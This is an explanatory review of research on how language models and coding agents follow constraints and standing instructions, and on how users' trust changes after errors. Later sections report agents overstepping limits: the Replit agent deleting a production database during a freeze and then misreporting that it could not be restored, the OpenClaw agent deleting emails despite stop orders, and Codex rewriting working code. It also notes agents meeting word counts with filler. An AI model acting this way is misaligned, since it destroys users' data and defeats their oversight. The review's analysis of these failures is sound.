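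Reasoning improves scores on harder tests, including ComplexIF. He and colleagues found that using normal rather than minimal reasoning on *AdvancedIF* raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 58.2 to 63.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.9 to 68.4, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.2 points.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) offers the best explanation of the conflict. It compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the task-level pass rate on IFEval fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points for five Qwen3 models, rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three of four Hunyuan models, and didn't change for the fourth. Although these average changes are small, 10 to 24 per cent of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped with constraints that need planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of a text, but hurt with constraints on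 exact form, where one stray comma is enough to fail.

Senthil Kumar drew up these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Hunyuan models are the better test of whether the split holds. They showed the same split with reasoning, gaining 11 to 20 points on planning and losing 5 to 10 on exact form. Part of the loss occurs because longer answers have more room for mistakes. When Qwen3 answers with and without reasoning were similar in length, the loss on exact form fell from 8.5 points to about 2.

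The type of constraint therefore explains much of the disagreement. Of IFEval's 25 constraint types, nine belong to the exact-form group and only five to the planning group, while *AdvancedIF* requires a model to coordinate many constraints or carry them through a conversation. Results also depend on whether the model learned to reason in training or was only prompted to. They probably depend on how it uses the reasoning too, since a plan alone didn't help in Vasileva's test.

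Developers can also train models to reason about constraints. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that leave part of a constraint for the model to infer. For example, if a request asks for one heading per month in a quarterly report, the model has to work out that it needs three. The researchers represented each constraint as a graph of steps and trained Qwen3 models on worked examples that followed the graph. They then used reinforcement learning to reward meeting the constraints and reasoning well. The largest model's task-level rate on the researchers' own test rose from 21.4 to 57.6 per cent, and its scores on five outside tests rose by an average of 9.9 points.

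The original Qwen3 models already reasoned, so these gains don't show that reasoning beats not reasoning. Yang and colleagues did compare styles of reasoning on the same training requests. For the largest model, following the graph made almost no difference on their own test (41.9 against 41.8 per cent), so much of the improvement on that test came from practice on such requests. Following the graph did add 6 to 8 points on two tests of long conversations.

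### What helps without retraining

Users and developers who can't retrain a model still have four options.

| Method | What it can serve in the board summary | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the output format | The three headings, as fields in a template | Can't enforce tone or accuracy |
| Sampling several responses and keeping one | Anything with a reliable check, such as the word limit or a list of client names | All the responses may share a fault |
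| Revising after a check | The same, and tone if the judge is good | Some models respond badly to correction |
| Splitting the task | Third-quarter figures, extracted and checked before the writing starts | Joining the parts can break a limit on the whole text |

All four work on text. Trying an action five times and keeping the best attempt is not an option once an email has gone.

To force a format, software blocks every token that would break it. If $V$ is the set of tokens that the format allows next, the model's probability $P(s)$ for a token $s$ in that set becomes

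$$P_V(s) = \frac{P(s)}{\sum_{s' \in V} P(s')}$$

and every other token gets zero. If the format requires an opening bracket and the model gives it a probability of only 30 per cent, the software raises that to 100. The same method can enforce data types, permitted values and lengths, although a summary that simply stops at word 300 may end in mid-sentence.

Forcing a model to follow a format is mostly not what makes it reason worse, according to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Several earlier studies had blamed forced formats, but they had also changed the prompt or the format. With both held constant, forcing the format matched or improved accuracy, by up to 17.4 per cent. The paper's proof that forcing does no harm assumes that the model has finished reasoning and that the format permits the right answer, so it doesn't cover a model that must reason inside the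 format. For that case, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model with one billion parameters answered 15.2 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly in strict JSON, and 39.0 per cent when it wrote a free draft first. The manager's agent should likewise write the summary before fitting it into the board's template.

Vasileva found that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, which limits how much resampling helps. Switching models is also only a partial remedy, since Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models succeed and fail on the same prompts.

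The best models nearly always succeed when they can revise after an exact check. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for texts with an exact word count and certain required phrases. After each draft, a program reported how many words to add or cut and which phrases were missing. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0. Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded in only 43.0 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B did far better than the larger Qwen3 32B (79.4 against 30.0). In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. A word counter and a few revisions should therefore prevent nearly all length failures with a strong model, especially as "at most 300" is easier to meet than an exact count.

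Feedback helps more when it names the broken constraint. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 could repair both word count and tone when a checker told it which constraint it had broken. When it was told only that something was wrong, one instruction took 11 attempts. When *OctoBench* (2026) returned failed checks to coding agents as explicit constraints, the share of tasks with every instruction met rose by 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.8 points for ChatGLM-4.6. Revision is less dependable without an outside check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks where success is easy to verify.

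Splitting a task suits constraints that a model can handle one at a time, such as the required words in Li, Wang and colleagues' test. DeCRIM, a method from 2024, breaks a request into its constraints and uses them to refine the response. Vasileva expects such methods to work because failures build up constraint by constraint.

### The letter of a constraint and its purpose

The manager probably asked for at most 300 words because the board has little time. An agent can meet that limit by replacing ordinary words with abbreviations, joining words with hyphens, or leaving out the one finding that needs a long explanation. All three summaries would pass the word counter, but the board would find each harder to use than a clear one of 310 words.

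The methods that make models better at keeping to a word limit all target the word count, not the quality of the text. A model trained with a word-counting program gets the same reward for 290 words of filler as for a good summary. Training of this kind led one of Pyatkin and colleagues' models to answer a mathematics problem with repeated keywords. Focusing on the constraint may also make a model worse at the task. Qi and colleagues measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) seven models gave to the constraints while solving mathematics problems, and found that it was higher when the answer was wrong. This is only a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the higher attention and the wrong answer.

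A rubric could include a criterion such as "a board member can follow this in two minutes", but then the result depends on a judge again. The manager could also explain in her request why the limit exists, which would at least help the model decide what to cut. But the reason for a limit doesn't always justify leniency. If the board's document system cuts off everything after the 300th word, a summary of 310 words loses its last line, which may be the recommendation.

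## Whether agents keep to standing instructions while they work

Standing instructions are rules that should hold for a whole session or project. The finance manager, for example, could put "never send anything to the board without my approval" in a file that her agent reads at the start of every session, instead of repeating it in each request. The policy document of a τ-bench agent is another example, but most of the research concerns coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, which write and change software largely on their own. Before they start work on a project, these agents read a file of instructions from the project's developers, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

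Standing instructions are harder to keep than a word limit in a single request. The agent has more text to follow, including a system prompt and a description of every tool. It has to apply the rules at each step, perhaps an hour after reading them, while tool output such as files, web pages and error messages competes with them for the model's attention. If the agent breaks a rule, the damage may be permanent.

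### Long instructions and limited tools

For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor and the general assistant Manus. They added user requests, which GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. o1-mini met the most individual constraints, at 59.8 per cent, and no model met every constraint in more than 27.2 per cent of the instructions. GPT-4o met 58.5 per cent of individual constraints, compared with its score of 87.0 on IFEval. These models are old now, so the figures are a baseline for newer ones.

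Models did worst on constraints that apply only under some condition. o1-mini met 37.5 per cent of these, 43.2 per cent of the constraints on tools, and 80.8 per cent of those that the prompt conveyed through examples. Overall, it met 59.8 per cent of constraints. With 12 constraints per instruction, it would have met every constraint in only 0.2 per cent of instructions if its failures were independent, but it did so in 26.9 per cent. Its failures were therefore heavily clustered, and some prompts must have been far easier than others.

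AgentIF grades what a model writes in response to such a prompt. In CCTU, the test by Ye and colleagues, the model has to finish a job with working tools. Each of the 200 tasks has about nine tools and seven types of constraint. A program checks each step, and if the model breaks a constraint, it gets an explanation of what was wrong and has to try again.

GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of strict adherence, solving 18.2 per cent of tasks completely and without violations. None of the other eight models exceeded 17 per cent. The strict rate understates compliance because a model that breaks no rule but gets the answer wrong also fails. Still, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. The most common violations were making too many tool calls and leaving required content out of the final response. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing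 tasks by trial and error, which teaches them to disregard limits on the number of trials.

The ranking changes if violations that the model later corrects don't count against it. Claude Opus 4.6 then comes first with 34.2 per cent, up from 14.8, while GPT-5.2 rises only to 24.5. Opus broke more rules but was better at repairing the result. However, a model can't repair an email to the board after sending it, so the violation has to be caught first, for example by a program like the one in CCTU.

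### Compliance in coding projects

Newer models score higher on individual rules, though they were also tested on different rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. It spread the rules over the places where an agent finds instructions, such as the system prompt, the project file and tool descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9 per cent of the rules that applied during its runs, GPT-5.5 followed 83.1 per cent, and the weakest model followed 72.1 per cent. Each run had about 17 scored rules, so if failures were independent, Opus would follow all of them in only 7 per cent of runs. The true share is probably higher, given how much failures clustered in AgentIF.

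Some of this compliance is coincidence, because an agent may do what a rule requires even without the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore ran tasks with rules left out, to see what models do by default. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that go against the default. These scores are uncertain, because an LLM judge took part in 87 per cent of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62 per cent of the time.

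More than three quarters of the failures were omissions, such as skipping a required step, mostly because the tasks contained many more requirements than bans or limits. Agents broke 23.8 per cent of the requirements and 20.8 per cent of the bans and limits, so the manager shouldn't assume that a ban is much more likely to be followed than a requirement.

The tasks in *Harness-IF* are artificial. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied work that agents had done in real projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code or Codex in 268 public projects.

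One language model extracted the instructions from the files, and another wrote programs to check them. For each instruction, the second model wrote ten candidate programs and ten pairs of invented commits, in which one commit obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another program largely agreed with it. They then ran the accepted program on every real commit that touched the relevant type of file. Instructions dropped out at each stage:

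| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, with a concrete action for the agent | 8,726 |
| Checkable from the files in a commit | 6,552 |
| Checking program accepted | 4,123 |
| At least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

Mean compliance with these 2,053 instructions was 59.8 per cent, but few instructions were near the mean. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3 per cent in none, and the remaining 8.3 per cent in some.

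Small samples don't explain the split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, so their compliance rate had to be 0 or 100 per cent. But if agents had a 60 per cent chance of following any instruction in any commit, only 28 per cent of instructions with three commits would appear to be always or never followed ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$). The observed share among instructions with at least three commits was 87.3 per cent.

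Faulty checking programs are a bigger worry. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted programs and found that only 67 (71 per cent) faithfully checked the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. If a file says to give tests descriptive names, "for example login_test", such a program would fail every commit that lacks a test with exactly that name, and agents would appear never to follow the instruction. In the worst case, if every faulty program failed every commit, these errors would account for about three quarters of the instructions that agents seemed never to follow.

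Other errors make compliance look higher than it was. Most of the accepted programs mark a commit as compliant when they find nothing relevant in it, and although the researchers tried to filter out such commits, some probably remained. Voria and colleagues also couldn't observe what agents would have done without the file. An agent that obeys a naming rule in a project that already follows it may be imitating the surrounding code. The figure of 59.8 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

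Agents followed instructions on how to write the code more often (63.6 per cent) than instructions on testing (49.2 per cent). Copilot's rate was 66.0 per cent and Claude Code's was 52.2, but their files contained different kinds of instruction, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions. The study also provides little evidence about rules like the manager's. The researchers had to exclude instructions to run a linter (a program that checks code for style and errors) because doing so leaves no trace in the files, and they would have had to exclude a ban on sending something for the same reason. Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions concerned security.

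### Does it matter how the file is written?

Developers can find plenty of advice on how to write these files. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) listed six common faults from 14 articles and checked for them in 100 popular projects. They found that 62 per cent of the files contained rules that a linter or formatter already enforces, and 35 per cent contained specialised instructions that most sessions don't need. They classed 42 per cent as too long, using a limit of 200 lines in keeping with the documentation from Anthropic, which warns that longer files reduce adherence. The other faults are contradictions, references to documents that don't say what the documents are for, and files that an agent generated and nobody revised. The study didn't test whether any of these faults do harm.

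*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested some of this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The configuration file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". Agents never added the comment without this instruction, so compliance was not coincidental. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
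|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7 and 64.0% |
| Instruction at the top or bottom of the file | 67.7 and 61.8% |
| Instructions in one, two or four files | 67.7, 68.2 and 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradictory instruction in another file | 63.7 and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence that length and contradictions made no difference is fairly strong, but the experiment could have missed effects of up to about six points for position and splitting. Surprisingly, even a second file that forbade such comments didn't lower compliance. However, adding a comment is a very simple rule, and a long file might still lower compliance more for rules that need judgement.

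The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 84.4 per cent of functions when they built a button, but to only 45.1 per cent when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each further function was associated with about 5.6 per cent lower odds that the agent would add the comment. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds and the probability would be

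$$4 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 2.25 \qquad\qquad \frac{2.25}{1 + 2.25} \approx 69\%$$

A single further function would lower the chance only from 80 to 79 per cent.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data rather than setting out to test it, so it needs an independent repeat. It also appeared in a second project and with Claude Opus 4.6. The decline was much less regular than the formula suggests. On one task, building an analytics page, the odds of following the rule fell by about 17 per cent per function, which would reduce an 80 per cent chance to 39 per cent after ten more functions. Another task, adding a login system, showed no overall decline. The first omission typically came at the fourth function, so a developer who checked only the first two or three would often conclude that the agent was following the rule.

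Wording seems to matter more than layout. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same rule with newer models on 86 tasks from ten projects. It put the rule in the last line of the file and worded it in four ways. A session passed only if every function had the required comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
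| "Add the comment …" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a function, add …" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a function without …" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct one for all three models, even though the condition held in every session counted. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent first has to notice that the condition applies, which makes the rule easier to overlook. Giving a reason helped one model and hurt another, so a team that switches models may have to rewrite its file. The researchers tried only one sentence in each style, so the differences may come partly from those particular sentences. The low score for "never" also shouldn't alarm the manager too much, because that sentence still requires an extra step, unlike a plain ban on sending.

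### When the file is out of date

An agent can also follow an instruction file too faithfully. Suppose a team's CLAUDE.md says to use "print" for progress messages, and the team later moves its whole program to a logging system without updating the file. An agent that follows the file would then add "print" commands to code that uses logging everywhere else.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file conflicted with the code. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each one. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file.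 The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

According to Xu and Wu, agents behave this way because their software presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions so that a malicious web page, for example, can't take control of an agent. As a result, an outdated description of the code in the instruction file takes priority over the code itself.

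If that is right, another instruction should be able to reverse the result. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report every conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4 per cent of choices, stopped rewriting it, and passed the tests in every run.

Whether the agents were wrong to follow the file depends on what the developers wanted. In these projects the file was always out of date, but a team that has just decided to move from "print" to logging may change the file first and the code later. The added sentence would then make the agent continue the old practice. The study didn't test this case. An agent can't always tell whether the file or the code is newer, so reporting the conflict, as Claude Code did, is useful even when the agent follows the wrong one. Rewriting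 working code without being asked is harder to justify.

Outdated instruction files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects that found developers had never modified 73.8 per cent of the instruction files after first saving them. Even the AGENTS.md file in Codex's own project contained, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

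### Rules that require the agent to stop

Agents seem much worse at following rules that tell them to leave work undone than rules that add a step to it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 problems to fix in open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some projects required contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks, and others banned AI contributions.

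The agents seldom found out about the rules. When the software didn't load the relevant file automatically, they opened it only 3.5 per cent of the time. No agent refused to contribute to a project with a ban unless the researchers quoted the ban in AGENTS.md, and even then only one of the four agents, GPT-5.5, refused, in 3 of 30 runs. When a later message named the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its work, the most compliant agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 7 of 30 runs. By contrast, the agents ran missing checks in 90 to 100 per cent of cases after the same kind of message.

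These bans conflict with the user's request, since the agent can't both fix the problem and stay out of the project. A model may reasonably give the user more authority than the project's owners, but it should still mention the ban. The manager's prohibition is easier to follow because it comes from the user and doesn't prevent the agent from doing the task.

The agent might still break her prohibition if, for example, the drafts folder is full and it can only deliver the summary by sending it. *Persistence*, the tendency to keep going until a task is complete, makes agents more useful on long jobs, but *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) shows that it also leads them to break rules. In the paper's three test tasks, an agent could not finish without breaking a documented rule. It broke the rule when the simulated user stayed silent or agreed with everything, but when the user asked for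 the basis of each action, it left the task unfinished and reported back. Instructing the agent to document its own actions also reduced violations when no user was present.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to office work, with tasks such as deleting mailboxes that a company must keep because of a lawsuit. It argues that tests without pressure to break rules may understate how often agents break them when working alone. This is a fair criticism of most of the results above, because agents could finish those tasks without breaking a rule.

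### Two broken prohibitions

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent nevertheless deleted the project's production database (the live one, not a test copy), which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

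Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

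In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar failure on X. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox the agent started deleting messages, ignored her orders to stop, and continued until she reached the computer and ended the program.

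Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost the instruction. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Her inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary apparently left out the order to wait. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) opens with almost the same situation, in which an agent obeys an order to wait at first, but deletes ten emails after its history is summarised.

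*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that compaction summaries keep only a small share of the constraints users add during a task. The summaries drop instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. Some also contain approvals that the user never gave, and agents have acted on them. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

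Two cases can't show how often agents break standing instructions, and both became famous because they were dramatic. In both, however, the prohibition was only text that the model had to retain and follow, and the agent was fully able to do what it forbade. Replit responded by restricting what its agent could do. The finance manager could do the same by letting her agent save drafts but not send them. If the agent then lost an instruction, it might still write a bad summary, but it couldn't send it to the board.

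## How trust changes after an assistant gets something wrong

A broken constraint can lower a user's trust only if she notices it. How far her trust falls probably depends on whether she blames the model, her own request or the difficulty of the task. Researchers have studied how people notice errors, assign blame and lose trust, but mostly when the errors were wrong facts, poor forecasts or faulty plans, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to a missed word limit.

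### What chat users do

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, come closest to counting missed instructions. They asked 94 people to pick out responses that had dissatisfied them from a month of their ChatGPT conversations, and to say what was wrong and what they did next. Participants picked 377 responses, all from GPT-3.5, and could name several faults in each.

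| Complaint | Share of the 377 responses | Mean dissatisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the user's intent, instruction or context | 45% | 5.6 |
| Too general, unoriginal or thin | 28% | 5.1 |
| Disappointing length, structure or tone | 28% | 6.1 |
| False or inconsistent | 22% | 6.5 |
| Refused to answer | 7% | 6.4 |
| Hard to see the reasoning behind it | 7% | 4.8 |
| Unethical or biased | 1% | 6.3 |

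Missed instructions were evidently a common complaint, but the categories don't separate them from other problems. The first category includes responses that misread the user's situation, and the third includes responses that were too long even though the user had set no length limit. The shares of complaints also don't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because participants went looking for bad responses.

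*WildFeedback* (2024), which classified what users wrote in chat logs, gives a much lower figure than Kim and colleagues. It put only 3.9 per cent of dissatisfaction under "Ignored" and 7.0 per cent under style, and found that factual problems were prominent. Much of the gap may come from the method, because Kim and colleagues could ask users whether the model had ignored a limit, while a logged message such as "make it shorter" doesn't say.

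Their participants reacted to the bad responses as follows:

| What the user did next | Share of reactions | How well it worked (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Specified the request more closely | 38% | 6.0 |
| Nothing further in the chat | 34% | – |
| Pointed out or corrected the error | 15% | 4.2 |
| Repeated the request | 9% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task | 3% | 5.2 |

Adding a condition on format, such as "make it shorter", worked better than most tactics, with a mean of 6.5. According to Kim and colleagues, about 58 per cent of attempts resolved the problem. Users left about a third of the problems alone, so they would have resolved about 38 per cent overall, but the paper gives 28 per cent, which doesn't follow from its other figures. Doing nothing further doesn't always mean giving up, and the data doesn't distinguish a manager who deletes 40 surplus words by hand from one who gives up and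 closes the window. People who knew little about language models left the problem alone more often than those who knew a lot (39 against 31 per cent of reactions).

A newer and far larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. The researchers had a language model label each conversation, and it found friction in 49.7 per cent. They define friction as anything that slows the user down, including a clarifying question, so many of these cases weren't failures. In 79 per cent of the conversations with friction, users tried to fix the problem. Half of them corrected the assistant or supplied something missing, and 22 per cent reworded the request.

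These users look more persistent than the ChatGPT users of 2023, and better models may have made persistence more worthwhile. But the logs don't reveal when a user silently gave up on a summary because its tone was wrong. The labels are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues adjusted the instructions for each label until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. None of their published categories counts broken constraints separately.

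Some users give up when an assistant fails to correct its mistake. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people first rephrased or repeated the request, then restarted the conversation or tried another model. All the inexperienced participants tended to abandon the attempt, partly because they didn't know they could give feedback. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would stop engaging with ChatGPT. This is a correlation, and students who were already losing interest may have been quicker to complain. *When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes a similar range of reactions among customers of service chatbots, from active coping to withdrawal.

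None of this measures trust directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next but reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions. Researchers need experiments to study those.

### Failures that users miss

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a GPT-3.5 agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. Three of the plans had a flaw. One put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent would carry out only one of them.

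Most people trusted the flawed plans, even though these were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent said they trusted a given flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, compared with 81 to 97 per cent for a sound plan.

Being able to edit the plan didn't help people judge when to trust it. In all four groups, people's trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done about as well, since half the original plans were sound.

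One task came close to testing how people handle broken constraints. The user wanted a week in Japan with fixed dates, a list of sights, a visit to Nara on 4 October, and hotels under 10,000 yen a night. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was correct for 3 to 6 per cent of participants when the agent ran by itself, and for 22 or 23 per cent when people approved each action, so checking helped but usually didn't prevent the wrong result. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and newer agents would surely choose better, but that doesn't make people better at noticing bad choices.

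A tidy response can make a failure harder to notice. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed people asking for help with software such as PowerPoint. Most followed the steps without questioning them, and one participant kept trusting the assistant after it sent him to a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist. With one of the two assistants, 14 of 16 participants assumed the response was right because it was well formatted. The finance manager could likewise see three neat headings and a short text and assume that the agent had kept to the third quarter as well.

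Users may prefer a failure they don't recognise to an honest refusal. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals. An agent that says the report contains no third-quarter figures might therefore please the manager less than one that uses the year-to-date total without saying so, at least until someone on the board notices the substitution.

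### What users blame

There is less evidence on blame. In interviews for *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants who used a model to work with SQL, a database query language, trusted it more on tasks they thought it could manage. One used it "without doubt" for syntax questions because it had repeatedly done well on them. Trust also depended on whether people believed the model had the right context. A manager who realises she never told an agent when the financial year starts will probably blame her request if it reports on the wrong quarter, and her opinion of the agent may hardly change.

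The user and the model often both contribute to friction. Shao and colleagues traced 42 per cent of friction to vague requests that the model then misinterpreted. They attributed 39 per cent to the model alone, mostly to things it couldn't do, and 19 per cent to the user alone. When a model misinterprets a vague request, the user can't easily tell how much of the fault was hers. She will usually make the request more specific, but this doesn't show that she blames herself, since the wording is the only part she can change.

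When an assistant breaks a word limit, a user has less reason to doubt that the assistant is at fault, because "at most 300 words" is harder to misread than a vague instruction. But she may still be wrong about the reason, and think the assistant was careless when it simply counts badly.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on how people react when a machine errs are older than ChatGPT. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants either used application data to forecast how well business students had done or ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw how the model had done, some saw how a person had done (usually themselves), some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or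 the person's would determine their bonus.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and about 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

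The size of the effect varied a lot. The paper's test statistics for people who had seen both sets of forecasts, compared with people who had not seen the model's, convert to correlations between seeing the model perform and betting against it:

| Study | Choice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model or oneself, students | 0.38 |
| 3a | Model or oneself, airline passengers | 0.12 |
| 3b | The same, with more people | 0.15 |
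| 4 | Model or another person, students | 0.23 |

The effect was moderate in the first study and small for the airline forecasts, where the model's advantage was largest. Study 4 suggests that pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain the effect, because participants there chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, the effect was still statistically significant in three of the four studies.

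Confidence in the model fell modestly after people saw its forecasts. In the first study, it averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own errors did not detectably lower people's confidence in themselves. People who had seen no forecasts were slightly more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70), but those who had seen the model's forecasts were not. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. A small loss of trust can therefore change behaviour a lot if it leaves people no more confident in the machine than in the human.

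Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, which seems to contradict this. The two findings are compatible if people start out favourable to algorithms and turn away from them after seeing errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since participants who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasters. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests a similar sequence for language models, in which people rely too much on plausible output until they notice a mistake, and then rely on it too little.

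These results concern forecasts, where some error is unavoidable, but an assistant can meet a word limit exactly. The experiments don't show whether users would judge a missed limit more harshly because the assistant could have met it, or less harshly because they can fix it in a minute.

### How fast trust moves

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured trust and behaviour separately after every answer. Its 240 participants worked on three tasks, in varying order, with what looked like one AI assistant. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI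 was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Here it says

$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{current belief}}{n_0 + t}$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $t$ is the number of outcomes seen so far, and $n_0$ shows how firmly the person held the initial belief, measured in imagined earlier answers. Suppose the manager thinks her agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting a summary right, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten summaries. After one failure, the rule gives $(0 - 0.8)/11$, a fall of about 7 points.

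Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far (52 per cent in the main analysis), so the manager's estimate would fall by about 4 points. The analysis pools right and wrong answers, so errors could still weigh more heavily than successes.

Beliefs then affected delegation. With self-confidence held constant, a belief 10 points lower reduced the odds of letting the AI answer by about 17 per cent. The odds were also about 14 per cent lower for participants who were 10 points more confident in themselves. If the manager was equally likely to delegate the next summary or write it herself, a 4-point fall in her belief would lower her chance of delegating from 50 to about 48 per cent.

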